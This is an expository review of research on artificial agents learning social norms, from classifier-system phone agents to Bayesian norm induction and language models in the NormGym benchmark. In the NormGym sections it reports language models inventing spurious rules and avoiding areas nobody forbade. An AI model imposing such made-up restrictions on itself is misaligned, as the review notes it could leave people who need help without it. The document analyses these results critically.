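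Fitness has a large influence here because the parents are the rules that predict well, including those that reliably predict a bad outcome. Fitness also affects deletion, since each agent can keep only 30 rules and is more likely to delete unfit ones when it exceeds that limit.

### Explaining an action to a neighbour

If Alice's phone rings in a meeting without explanation, Bob's agent assumes that the only norm that applied was "ignore calls during a meeting" and sanctions her. An XSIGA prevents this by presenting its action set, here the urgent rule and the family rule, as an explanation.

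The neighbour's agent picks out those of these rules that it follows itself, adds the norm that the ringing violated, and runs its own decision procedure on them. If the procedure recommends the action the agent observed, the agent accepts the explanation and issues no sanction.

Suppose that another neighbour, Charlie, has an agent that follows the urgent rule but not the family rule, which tipped Alice's decision. With the same numbers that Alice's agent had before the call, Charlie's agent would score ringing at 0.48 and ignoring at 0.60, so it would sanction Alice. If it gave the urgent rule a fitness of 0.80 instead of 0.60, ringing would score 0.64 and it would not sanction her.

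Charlie's agent mainly learns from the explanation that the call was urgent, which it couldn't observe, but it judges the ringing by its own rules. A sanction from Charlie's agent then lowers the reward for Alice's agent, and Alice's agent adjusts the values of its rules in response. The procedure relies on honest reports, because a neighbour who hears only a ringtone can't check that the call was urgent.

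Because the rules determine the action, these explanations seem more trustworthy than a summary written afterwards, except when the agent explores. If it rings at random, its action set still contains every matching rule that recommends ringing, so its explanation would include rules that played no part in the choice.

### The phone-ringer experiment

Agrawal and colleagues tested the agents in a simulation. Each agent stays in one of the five kinds of location for 30 to 90 steps and then moves, with a 75% chance of going somewhere associated with its own family, friends or colleagues. At each step it has about a 5% chance of calling someone, who is equally likely to be a family member, a friend, a colleague or a stranger.

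Every decision affects the callee, the caller and the neighbours. The callee and caller receive these payoffs, where a known caller is a relative, friend or colleague:

| Call | Callee, if it rings | Callee, if ignored | Caller, if it rings | Caller, if ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casual, known caller | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Urgent, known caller | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
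| Casual, stranger | −1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Urgent, stranger | 0.50 | −0.25 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

A neighbour's payoff depends on the location and, for XSIGAs, on whether the neighbour accepts the explanation:

| Neighbour's payoff | Emergency room | Home | Party | Meeting or library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone rings, no explanation | 1.00 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| Phone rings, explanation accepted | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
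| Phone rings, explanation rejected | −1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.00 |

The societies differ in how their members weigh these payoffs. *Selfish* agents count only their own, *considerate* agents count only other people's, and *pragmatic* agents weigh everyone's equally. A mixed society is half pragmatic, a quarter selfish and a quarter considerate.

In each society, Agrawal and colleagues compared NSIGAs and XSIGAs with *fixed* agents, which never learn and follow norms that the researchers wrote. The norms are to answer calls at home, at parties and in the emergency room, to ignore them in meetings and libraries, and to answer every call except casual ones from strangers. These norms conflict in 17 of the 40 possible contexts, such as when a friend calls during a meeting, and the agent then chooses at random. Fixed agents are therefore a weak baseline.

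The researchers ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps and took three measurements. *Social experience* is a weighted total of the payoffs that an agent's actions bring to the people they affect. *Cohesion* is the share of interactions in which those people perceive the action as complying with a norm. *Adoption* is an average over the norms that emerged.

| Society | Agents | Social experience | Cohesion | Mean adoption |
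| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pragmatic | Fixed | 0.68 | 27.06% | – |
| Pragmatic | NSIGA | 1.21 | 55.65% | 96.49% |
| Pragmatic | XSIGA | 1.94 | 88.81% | 98.45% |
| Selfish | Fixed | 0.68 | 27.09% | – |
| Selfish | NSIGA | 1.10 | 49.20% | 96.07% |
| Selfish | XSIGA | 1.55 | 68.46% | 95.94% |

XSIGAs had the best social experience and cohesion in both the pragmatic and selfish societies, with large effect sizes. Adoption was significantly higher only in the pragmatic society, but it is not a very informative measure because the average includes only norms with more than 90% adoption. Agrawal and colleagues report that their main results are stable across societies that differ in generosity.

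The advantage of explaining is partly built into the payoffs. When a neighbour in a meeting accepts an explanation, their payoff for the ringing phone rises from −1.00 to 1.00, the same as if it had stayed silent. Cohesion has a similar problem because it measures perceived compliance. An XSIGA that acted exactly like an NSIGA could score higher on both payoff and cohesion just because some neighbours accepted its reasons. People mind an interruption less when they know the reason, but they probably still prefer not to be interrupted.

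The published social experience figures probably include other people's payoffs even in the selfish society, where the definition implies that only the callee's payoff counts. If only the callee's payoff counted, an agent that made the best choice on every call would average at most 0.875, yet both kinds of SIGA exceed 1. Fixed agents also score the same in both societies, 0.68.

### The norms that emerged

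In the pragmatic society, the two kinds of learning agent arrived at different norms.

| Agents | Norm | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XSIGA | Always ring | 91.2% |
| NSIGA | IF urgent THEN ring | 97.4% |
| NSIGA | IF caller is a colleague THEN ring | 93.1% |
| NSIGA | IF caller is family THEN ring | 92.7% |
| NSIGA | IF at home THEN ring | 92.4% |
| NSIGA | IF caller is a friend THEN ring | 92.2% |
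| NSIGA | IF in an emergency room THEN ring | 92.2% |

Several narrower norms also passed 90% among the XSIGAs, but Agrawal and colleagues list only "always ring" because it covers the rest. They attribute the difference to the sanctions. NSIGAs can't justify a ringing phone, so they ring where the benefit is large enough to outweigh a neighbour's likely reaction, while XSIGAs can often avoid the sanction by justifying the ring.

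The payoffs don't clearly support calling "always ring" a socially intelligent norm. Suppose a stranger makes a casual call to someone at home, with one neighbour who expects the phone to ring. Ringing gives the callee −1.50, the caller 0.50 and the neighbour 0.67, a total of −0.33. Ignoring the call gives them 1.50, −0.50 and −0.33, a total of 0.67. If the payoffs are simply added, ringing has the higher total only with three or more such neighbours. So once everyone expects phones to ring, the norm can sustain itself in crowded places, even though the callee would rather not take the call.

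The agents may not have stored this norm as a single rule. XCS favours rules that predict reward accurately, and a rule for ringing at every call would predict it poorly because some calls bring far more reward than others. Agrawal and colleagues measure adoption as compliance, and an agent can comply with several narrower ringing rules that together cover its calls.

In the selfish society, the norms included

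IF caller is a stranger ∧ ¬urgent THEN ignore

This norm matches the callee's payoffs exactly. The callee's payoff for a stranger's casual call is −1.50 if the phone rings and 1.50 if it doesn't, while for every other kind of call the callee does better if it rings. The agents learned this exception by trial and error, without anyone writing the rule. But the researchers set the payoffs, and a reader could have quickly derived the norm from them.

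The same goes for ringing in the emergency room, which emerged in a simulation where neighbours in that room gain 1.00 if they hear someone else's phone and lose 1.00 if it stays silent. Agrawal and colleagues also examine other payoffs, but the experiment can't establish which norms real people would reach with such phones. That would require payoffs based on people's actual reactions.

The context's three properties also limit what an agent can learn. It can't learn "ring if the same person has called twice in a row" or "ignore calls when the room is full", because it perceives neither repeated calls nor the number of people nearby. Adding properties would allow such rules but also slow learning. An agent receives on average about 500 calls per run, or roughly a dozen for each combination of location, caller and urgency. A rule that always brings −1.50, and whose prediction and error start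 at zero, needs more than 60 uses before its error falls below the 0.01 threshold, so many of the most specific rules must have ended the run with unsettled numbers.

### Explanations and privacy

Agrawal and colleagues also compared XSIGAs with Poros, a 2018 framework by Ajmeri, Singh and others. Poros agents keep no explicit norms. An agent that breaks with expectations reveals its full context, so that others can judge the action from that agent's position. Cohesion was almost the same, at 74.25% for Poros and 73.77% for XSIGAs, but XSIGAs decided about 50 times faster. They also kept slightly more information private, with a privacy score of 0.197. Explicit rules made the agents faster and more legible with almost no loss of cohesion, at least in this small scenario.

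The gain in privacy may not carry over to other settings. Tzeng and colleagues studied it in a simulated pandemic, where 200 agents choose whether to wear a mask and justify their choice to whoever they meet. The context consists of the place, the relationship, the infection risk, the agent's own preference and whether the observer values health or freedom. *Share-All* agents reveal everything, as Poros agents do, and *Share-Rules* agents present the rules behind their action, much as XSIGAs do. *Exanna* agents, the new design, start from the same rules but remove any private condition that relates to neither party's values.

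| Measure | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private information kept | 0.00 | 0.0000134 | 0.25 |
| Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Over ten runs of 30,000 steps, agents that shared rules without a filter hid almost none of their private information, probably because an agent combines all the rules in its action set. Each rule may mention only two or three properties, but together they can reveal the whole context. Exanna agents hid a quarter of their private information, and observers accepted their explanations slightly more often.

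The filter makes the explanation less accurate, however. One of the examples concerns Bella, who goes without a mask because there is no infection risk, she is with a colleague and she prefers not to wear one. If her agent leaves out the preference, the colleague receives

IF no risk ∧ with a colleague THEN don't wear a mask

This is broader than the rule Bella's agent used, and it may be false of Bella if her preference changes. An agent that edits its reasons to protect privacy loses some of the advantage of using rules to choose its actions.

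Many of the mask norms were also long. One that emerged in all three societies uses every property. Under this norm, an agent that prefers not to wear a mask and sees no risk still wears one when it meets a health-minded colleague at the office. Exanna societies also produced shorter norms, such as IF prefers not to wear ∧ with a colleague ∧ at the office THEN wear. Tzeng and colleagues warn that the number of possible states could explode with this approach, as with other rule-based learning.

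In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (2026), SIGA designers Ajmeri and De Vos and their colleagues have since proposed detecting when a society's norms diverge from its members' values, and correcting this by refining the norms and influencing the values.

### Classifier systems beyond the phone ringer

A phone call is an easy case for XCS because the reward is immediate. ECJ lists long chains of actions with delayed rewards among the method's persisting limitations. The SIGA update, as published, has no term for future reward. It would give no credit to the earlier steps in Woodgate and colleagues' berry world, where an agent may walk several steps before it reaches food.

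*Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) concerns ACS2, whose rules also predict how an action will change the environment. An ACS2 agent compares these predictions with what happens, so it can learn how its environment works even without a reward. In XCSF, each rule attaches a linear formula to a region of the input, which suits numerical problems but gives a reader more to interpret than a single action.

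IF–THEN rules don't guarantee a model people can use. Heider (2025), in *Disentangling the Model Selection Tasks for Improved Explainability*, asked people in a manufacturing business what they needed from a learning system. They preferred explainable models to black boxes, and their answers suggested that classifier systems would suit them, but the major existing classifier systems couldn't produce the kind of model they described. Heider built a simpler one, SupRB, with clearer objectives for choosing how many rules to keep and where to place them. In tests on real-world data, it produced small, accurate models.

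## Inferring norms by watching other agents

The phone agents and the berry agents learn from their own rewards. A newcomer to an established society can also watch the other agents, and so avoid breaking rules that nobody has told it about. But watching mainly shows what agents usually do. Social psychologists distinguish *descriptive norms*, what most members of a group do, from *injunctive norms*, what most members think people should do. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* applies this distinction to child development. For example, a newcomer who sees every shopper turn left at the entrance can't tell by watching whether the store requires it or the shoppers are going to get milk.

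Behaviour that disadvantages the agent is more informative. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) proposed that people think of norms as constraints shared by everyone in a setting, and of desires as belonging to individuals. If people with different destinations all walk around a lawn that lies in their way, a shared rule explains this better than each person separately disliking grass. Tan later built agents that reason in a similar way.

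### Norms as hypotheses

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) put their agents in a grid world of apple orchards beside a river. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian" and has a marked territory, but nothing physically stops the others from taking apples there.

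A norm in this system is a function that takes an agent's history of states and actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for a violation. It has one of two forms.

A prohibition is a pair ⟨Prohib, Post⟩. Prohib picks out some actions, and Post, the *postcondition*, describes a forbidden result. An agent violates the norm if it takes one of those actions and the postcondition is true in the next state. In the property norm, the action is moving to a cell, and the postcondition is

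cell holds an apple ∧ cell is in someone else's territory

An obligation is a triple ⟨Pre, Post, τ⟩ of a precondition, a postcondition and a deadline in steps. The cleaner's obligation has the precondition *river more than 30% dirty ∧ agent looks like a cleaner*, the postcondition *agent has cleaned the river* and a deadline of 20 steps. An agent violates the obligation if the precondition comes true but the postcondition does not by the deadline.

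These forms record more than the pair ⟨pre, act⟩ in RAWL·E. An obligation specifies a result, and the agent must find the means, which may take many steps. The forms also show whether a norm requires or forbids something (its "character"), which a plain IF–THEN rule omits.

Oldenburg and Tan combined predicates and numerical thresholds into 68 candidate norms (31 prohibitions and 37 obligations). The learner must work out which ones the society follows, and it can't discover a norm that isn't on the list. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) traces the use of Bayesian tests on candidate norms back to Stephen Cranefield and colleagues.

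### From a prior of 0.05 to an accepted norm

The learner assumes that other agents pursue their own rewards and treat breaking a norm as a cost. For a candidate norm ν, it plans from the other agent's point of view and computes Q^ν(s, a), the value of action a in state s if ν is in force. It then expects better actions to be more likely, though never certain:

P(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a))

After seeing what the others do, the learner updates its belief in the norm by Bayes' rule:

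new belief in ν ∝ P(observed actions | s, ν) × old belief in ν

The arithmetic is easier in odds, the probability that the norm holds divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed action if the norm holds divided by its probability if the norm doesn't hold. Every candidate norm starts with a probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. The learner accepts a norm and begins to comply when its probability reaches 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. The evidence therefore has to multiply the odds by 361 (19 × 19).

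Suppose an agent standing beside an apple in a neighbour's territory can only take the apple, worth 1, or walk past, worth 0. With no norm, the probability of walking past is 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. The experiment subtracts 1 from the value of an action that violates a prohibition, so under the property norm both options are worth 0 and the probability of walking past is 0.50. The likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.27, or 1.86 using the unrounded probabilities.

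| Times an agent walks past | Odds that the norm holds | Belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 14.0 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 26.0 | 0.96 |

Ten observations are enough, and the learner can collect them quickly if it watches several agents. If an agent takes the apple instead, the ratio is 0.50/0.73 = 0.68, which cancels only about three-fifths of the evidence from one walk past. In this example, the learner's belief would tend to rise as long as agents left the apple alone more than 38% of the time. The real planner compares more actions and looks up to 20 steps ahead, so its ratios will differ. Still, with a violation cost this low, the learner expects frequent lapses even from agents who follow the norm, so each lapse lowers its belief only slightly.

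The update also depends on two simplifications. The learner assumes that everyone else already knows the norms, so it does not have to model their uncertainty. It also judges each candidate norm as if no other norm existed. This *mean-field approximation* treats the candidates as independent, so the learner updates one probability for each of the 68 candidates instead of comparing all 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) possible sets of norms.

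### Four real norms and nine false ones

In the main experiment, a learner joined three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents followed up to five norms, including the property norm, the cleaner's obligation and a duty on farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times and measured *recall*, the share of the society's norms that the learner accepted, and *precision*, the share of the learner's accepted norms that the society followed.

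With five active norms, recall reached 0.83 and precision ended at 0.32. The learner therefore found about 4.2 of the five norms. If those made up 32% of what it accepted, it accepted about 13 norms, of which roughly nine were false. The last two columns below come from the same calculation and are estimates, because the published figures are averages over runs.

| Steps | Precision | Recall | Real norms accepted | False norms accepted |
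| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

Watching for longer didn't correct the errors. In the last 75 steps, the learner gained about 0.2 real norms and 1.1 false ones. The learner also didn't make fewer mistakes in societies with fewer norms. When the experienced agents followed a single norm, precision was 0.06, which again works out to about nine false norms. Precision is higher with five norms mostly because there are more real ones to find.

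One of the two causes Oldenburg and Tan identify is that agents sometimes comply with a ban by accident. Learners came to accept a ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty. No such ban was in force, but the agents cleaned the river so regularly that it rarely got that dirty. Each cleaning probably counted as evidence for the ban, because the learner looks ahead when it plans, and an agent subject to the ban would have a good reason to clean the river early to avoid having to stand still.

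The formula for expected actions makes this kind of error likely. Suppose the neighbour's apple is worthless, so that taking it and walking past are both worth 0. Without a norm, the learner expects the agent to walk past half the time. With a prohibition, it expects the agent to do so 73% of the time. After seeing agents walk past 16 times, the learner accepts the prohibition, although they just did not want the apple.

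The other cause is overlap between candidate norms. An agent that cleans whenever the river is more than 30% dirty also complies with "clean when it is more than 40% dirty". The list contains six weaker versions of the cleaner's obligation and eight narrower versions of the property norm, such as one that applies only where fewer than three apples grow nearby. A learner that evaluated whole sets of norms together could infer that the general norm already explains the behaviour, which statisticians call *explaining away*. The mean-field approximation rules this out, so the same evidence supports every version.

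Precision counts both kinds of error equally, but their effects are very different. An agent's behaviour won't change if it accepts a weaker version of a norm it already follows, whereas accepting the ban on moving beside a dirty river may prevent it from walking over to clean the river. The paper doesn't report how many of the nine or so false norms are of each kind, so it is hard to say how much harm the low precision does.

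The learner also missed a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. Its belief in this duty averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps, because the farmer had to chase the cleaner around the grid and often failed to pay in time. The learner took these failures as evidence that no duty existed.

Oldenburg and Tan point out that their method needed 300 steps, while earlier methods, which adjust an agent's habits through sanctions, needed millions. The comparison favours their method, however, because their learner starts with the list of candidate norms, sees everything that happens and has a reasonably accurate model of how the world works and how other agents plan.

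### Passing norms on and inventing them

Agents in these experiments don't punish each other. The designers gave each agent a motive to comply with the norms it accepts, so a norm survives only if agents learn it from each other's behaviour. Oldenburg and Tan tested this with six agents, two in each role, that died after a fixed lifespan and were replaced by novices. A prohibition on overharvesting apples passed from one generation to the next even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out, and even lifespans of 600 steps didn't reliably preserve them. Every agent can demonstrate a prohibition at almost any time, whereas a novice cleaner can learn the cleaner's duties only from the other cleaner. The agents also drew a new sample of norms to follow every ten steps, so they often abandoned an obligation before fulfilling it.

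Norms also emerged among three learners with no experienced agents to copy. Each learner repeatedly drew norms at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and followed them for 15 steps. If one of them happened to try out a ban on moving, the others saw it pass up rewards for no visible reason and became more confident that the ban existed. They were then more likely to follow it themselves, which gave the first agent further evidence. Over 300 steps the three converged on shared beliefs, including these:

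| Norm | Runs, out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| IF river more than 55% dirty THEN don't move | 8 |
| IF river more than 60% dirty THEN don't move | 8 |
| IF river more than 30% dirty ∧ looks like an egalitarian THEN clean the river | 8 |
| IF facing east THEN don't move | 6 |
| IF facing west THEN don't move | 4 |

The paper prints the frequencies as percentages such as 0.61%, but they are evidently fractions, since 8/13 is 0.615. The cleaning norm is useful, but the ban on moving while facing east has no function. Oldenburg and Tan call such norms "silly" but note that they may help to stabilise a normative system. They attribute the result to the built-in motive to comply, which makes an agent follow a norm without considering whether it is worth following.

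In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024) tried to keep agents from learning false norms by having them test norms in practice. Their simulation uses records from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don. Agents consider two real protocols, including the use of three standard diagnostic tests, and six invented norms chosen from a pool of 30. The agents learned both protocols without becoming confident in any invented norm. However, the simulation gives agents a reward of 1 for following a protocol and a penalty of up to 3 for breaking one, so testing a norm directly shows whether it is real, much as a sanction would. The method offers less help when following an invented norm has no downside and brings no reaction.

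### Treating a lone action as an obligation

A cautious learner can do without probabilities and treat whatever it hasn't seen as forbidden. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, built such a learner. It watches demonstrations by agents that it assumes never break a norm, and sorts the actions in each state as follows:

1. The first time it sees an action in a state, it records the action as obligatory there.
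2. If it later sees a different action in the same state, neither can be obligatory, so it records both as permitted.
3. It adds any further actions it sees in that state to the permitted ones.
4. It treats every action it has not seen there as forbidden.

For example, if the first shopper goes north from the entrance, the learner records an obligation to go north. If a second shopper goes east, both directions become permitted. South remains forbidden until a shopper goes that way.

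A single demonstration is enough to create an obligation. Young children sometimes make a similar inference. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, three-year-olds who have seen an adult use an object once protest when someone uses it differently.

Scheutz and Little mention that the learner could keep just one list of observed actions per state and call an action obligatory when it is the only one listed so far. They acknowledge that an apparently obligatory action may simply be the best one in that state, and an apparently forbidden one may only be inefficient.

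Inferring the norms first makes the agent's later learning faster and safer. After the demonstrations, the agent learns its task by ordinary reinforcement learning, but it explores only in states with more than one permitted action. In every other state it takes the obligatory action. If the demonstrators broke no norms and every action has a predictable result, the agent can't break one either.

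### The supermarket

Scheutz and Little tested the learner in a simulated supermarket with twelve monitored norms, including bans on shoplifting, colliding with shelves and leaving through the entrance. In the first experiment, the agent had to find the shopping baskets from any starting point. The state was its position on a 19-by-23 grid, where 88 of the 437 squares were inaccessible or already at the goal. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learner trained for 2,500 episodes, with rewards of −1 per step, −50 per norm violation and +1,000 for reaching the baskets.

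From 1,000 demonstrations, the learner recorded an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 remaining squares, or 80%. This left it very little to learn, so it completed the task nearly every time from the first episodes, whereas an unconstrained learner took about 1,500 episodes to perform well. The comparison leaves out the 2,500 episodes used to train the demonstrator, so the method saves time only when competent demonstrators are already available.

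Few if any of the 278 obligations can be real, because none of the twelve monitored norms requires a shopper to walk in a particular direction. An open area often has several equally short routes to the baskets, and if the demonstrator always goes east before north, an obligation to go east is inferred. The demonstrations were also unlikely to differ much, because a single trained agent produced them all. More varied shoppers would have turned many of these obligations into permissions.

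In the second experiment, the learner inferred more general obligations by comparing two complete shopping trips. It found the locations that both shoppers visited and checked which facts about the shopper changed between one shared location and the next. If the shopper had no basket before and had one afterwards, the learner inferred that a shopper must at some point hold a basket. From two trips with different shopping lists, it inferred obligations to get a basket, put food in it, pay and go to the exit.

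These rules are much easier to read than 278 arrows on a grid, and an agent could use them to explain itself ("I had to pay before leaving"). But their sequence closely follows the plan the experimenters gave the demonstrator: fetch a basket, collect the items, pay and leave. Only paying corresponds to a monitored norm. The store's norms don't require a shopper with one carton of milk to take a basket, for example. Moving to a higher level of description made the rules more general but didn't separate the required steps from the customary ones.

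The guarantee against violations has limits too. If an action can have an unexpected result, the agent may land in a state that no demonstrator visited, where every action counts as forbidden, so it cannot leave. Scheutz and Little leave this problem to future work. The grid position also omits the other shoppers, so an action that was harmless in a demonstration could cause a collision when someone is standing in the next square.

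Both methods infer requirements from behaviour that has other causes. The Bayesian learner compares a norm with the agents' own interests as explanations for their behaviour, but it needs a list of candidate norms and a model of those interests. Scheutz and Little's learner needs neither, but it accepts far more false obligations. Neither study gives the learner data on how agents react to violations, which would be the most direct evidence that a norm exists.

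### Language models as newcomers

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies that evidence with a benchmark in which a newcomer enters a small grid world, such as a café, with six to ten agents. One hidden norm applies to everyone, and any agent that breaks it receives a red cross on the same step, which all agents can see. The newcomer has to complete its own errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. It earns 10 points for each goal and loses 20 for each violation.

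The 50 norms are arbitrary, so a language model can't rely on customs it picked up in training. They fall into four families.

| Family | Norms | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue runs one step left of the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | At most one agent may occupy the marked zone |

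For each norm, the newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At every step it chooses an action and writes down its current belief about the norm in ordinary language, with a level of confidence. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. The newcomer then keeps its final belief for six test episodes, three in the café and three in a new setting such as a bank or a library. Li, Zhang and colleagues arranged the test episodes so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. The main measure is *joint success*, the percentage of episodes in which the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

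The tests covered seven language models available in September 2026: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open-weight models. The table gives joint success by family in the café, and overall joint success in both kinds of setting.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
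| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human per norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

None of the smaller models exceeded 4%. The errands were easy for the large models, and Opus 5 scored 95.7% on reaching its goals. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when it was given the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm rather than obeying it. The human row shows that people can solve the tasks, but it doesn't show average performance, because it reports the best of about four attempts at each norm. Fifty people played two norms each from a set of 25.

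Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks, the type of network in a RAWL·E agent, for a million steps on each norm. With no penalties for violations or collisions, one version always reached its goals in the café, but its joint success was only 6.7%. With the penalties, its joint success was 8.0% and its score for reaching goals fell to 10.7%. Penalties alone had mostly taught it to avoid moving. It waited on more than half of its steps, and in about a fifth of the episodes it only waited.

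### Where the models went wrong

The larger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching agents comply.

In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that an agent must not move within six squares of someone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a sanction. Every violation in NormGym brings an immediate sanction, so the first of those moves refuted the belief. The model kept it until step 96, when it received a sanction for one of its own moves. Oldenburg and Tan's learner has the opposite weakness, because it draws conclusions from everything other agents do, including what they do for reasons unrelated to norms.

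The models also over-learned. Li, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to split each final belief into separate rules and compare them with the true norm. For Claude Opus 5, 43% of the rules were spurious additions and 29% repeated the task instructions, so at most 28% were correct or partly correct. In GPT-5.6 Sol's own beliefs, the share was 34%. When the norm was a queue that bends to the left, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a compulsory route to the exit and several forbidden areas.

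Opus 5 still had the highest joint success, which the scoring helps explain. An agent that avoids an open area loses 0.1 points for each extra step, while one that breaks the real norm loses 20 points and fails the episode. Excess caution therefore does little harm in NormGym, as long as the agent reaches its goals within 100 steps. It would do more harm in the care home that Li, Zhang and colleagues give as an example, if a robot stayed out of a room where a resident needed help.

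### Telling a norm from a shared quirk

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol, as a newcomer in NormGym, does well by copying whatever the other agents do. They took eight norms on which the model had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm, such as pausing after every step. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight. It did worse on the two norms that forbid a door, and for one of them it inferred a rule about queueing and giving way from the pauses. This is fairly good evidence against simple copying, at least for the norms that are easiest for the model.

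Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found much more copying in a different setting. Their newcomer is a small language model that answers exam questions and can improve its answers by consulting two other models. Those models reply only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as including a particular symbol. Otherwise the newcomer receives "No response." Another model, which can be larger, studies earlier conversations and edits the newcomer's messages to fit the norm.

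Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents individual quirks that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied these along with the norm, and editing models that followed the norm better tended to copy more quirks. In one case the norm was a single symbol, but the editing model's description of it also required a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

The conversations contained enough information to avoid this. If one established agent never uses a triangle and the others still talk to it, triangles aren't required. But the sanctions were much less informative than NormGym's. NormGym's red cross appears directly after the offending move, while "No response." doesn't show what was missing from a message of several paragraphs. Copying everything is reasonable in those conditions if it has no downside.

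Wynn and colleagues therefore put models that copied at a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the established agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly all the models, and by more than half with the strongest editing model, Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models went on copying despite the disadvantage, whereas children copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment introduced the word limit and the new quirks together, and a tight limit could lower accuracy by itself.

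Training has so far helped only a little. Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of their norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm raised its judging accuracy from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success in the full game stayed at zero. Training it both to judge moves and to choose compliant actions raised joint success to 13.7%. Even then, its beliefs about the norm barely changed when it watched other agents comply or receive sanctions.

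## How much the precondition language can express

A learner can find only the norms that its rule language can state. Oldenburg and Tan's learner chose among 68 candidate norms that the researchers had assembled in advance. The language models in NormGym could write any norm, but most of the norms they wrote were wrong or irrelevant. The table gives a norm for each of six languages, ordered roughly from least to most expressive.

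| Language | A norm it can state | How the language above would manage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Properties joined by "and" | Ring for urgent calls from family | – |
| Any Boolean expression ("and", "or", "not") | Ignore colleagues and strangers in meetings and libraries | Four separate rules |
| First-order logic, which has variables | Ring if anyone in the room is related to the caller | A condition for every pair of people |
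| Temporal logic | After missing an urgent call, ring back before the end of the day | Only if the state includes a record of missed calls |
| Defeasible and deontic logic | Keep the phone silent in a meeting, and if it rings anyway, apologise | It could link ringing to apologising but not record that the ringing was wrong |
| Plain English | Ignore calls when answering would be rude | Only if someone first defines "rude" |

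The order is approximate. The second and third languages each contain the one above, but a designer can add time, exceptions or duties to any of the first three.

### Counting the rules for a phone

The phone agents of Agrawal and colleagues face 40 contexts (five locations × four relationships × two levels of urgency). For each property, a precondition built with "and" either names one value or leaves the property out. That gives (5 + 1) × (4 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 90 preconditions, including the empty one in "always ring". With two actions, there are 180 possible rules.

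A Boolean expression can pick out any set of contexts, however unrelated. Each of the 40 contexts is either in the set or outside it, so there are 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) different preconditions. There are just as many policies that always take the same action in the same context, because the precondition of a single rule ending in THEN ring can cover exactly the contexts in which the agent rings.

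The simpler language can still describe all these policies if the agent may hold several rules, but some policies need a lot of them. Ignoring colleagues and strangers in meetings and libraries takes four rules, one for each pairing of person and place. A precondition that joins ten either–or conditions, (a ∨ b) ∧ (c ∨ d) and so on, has only 20 properties but takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules to write without "or".

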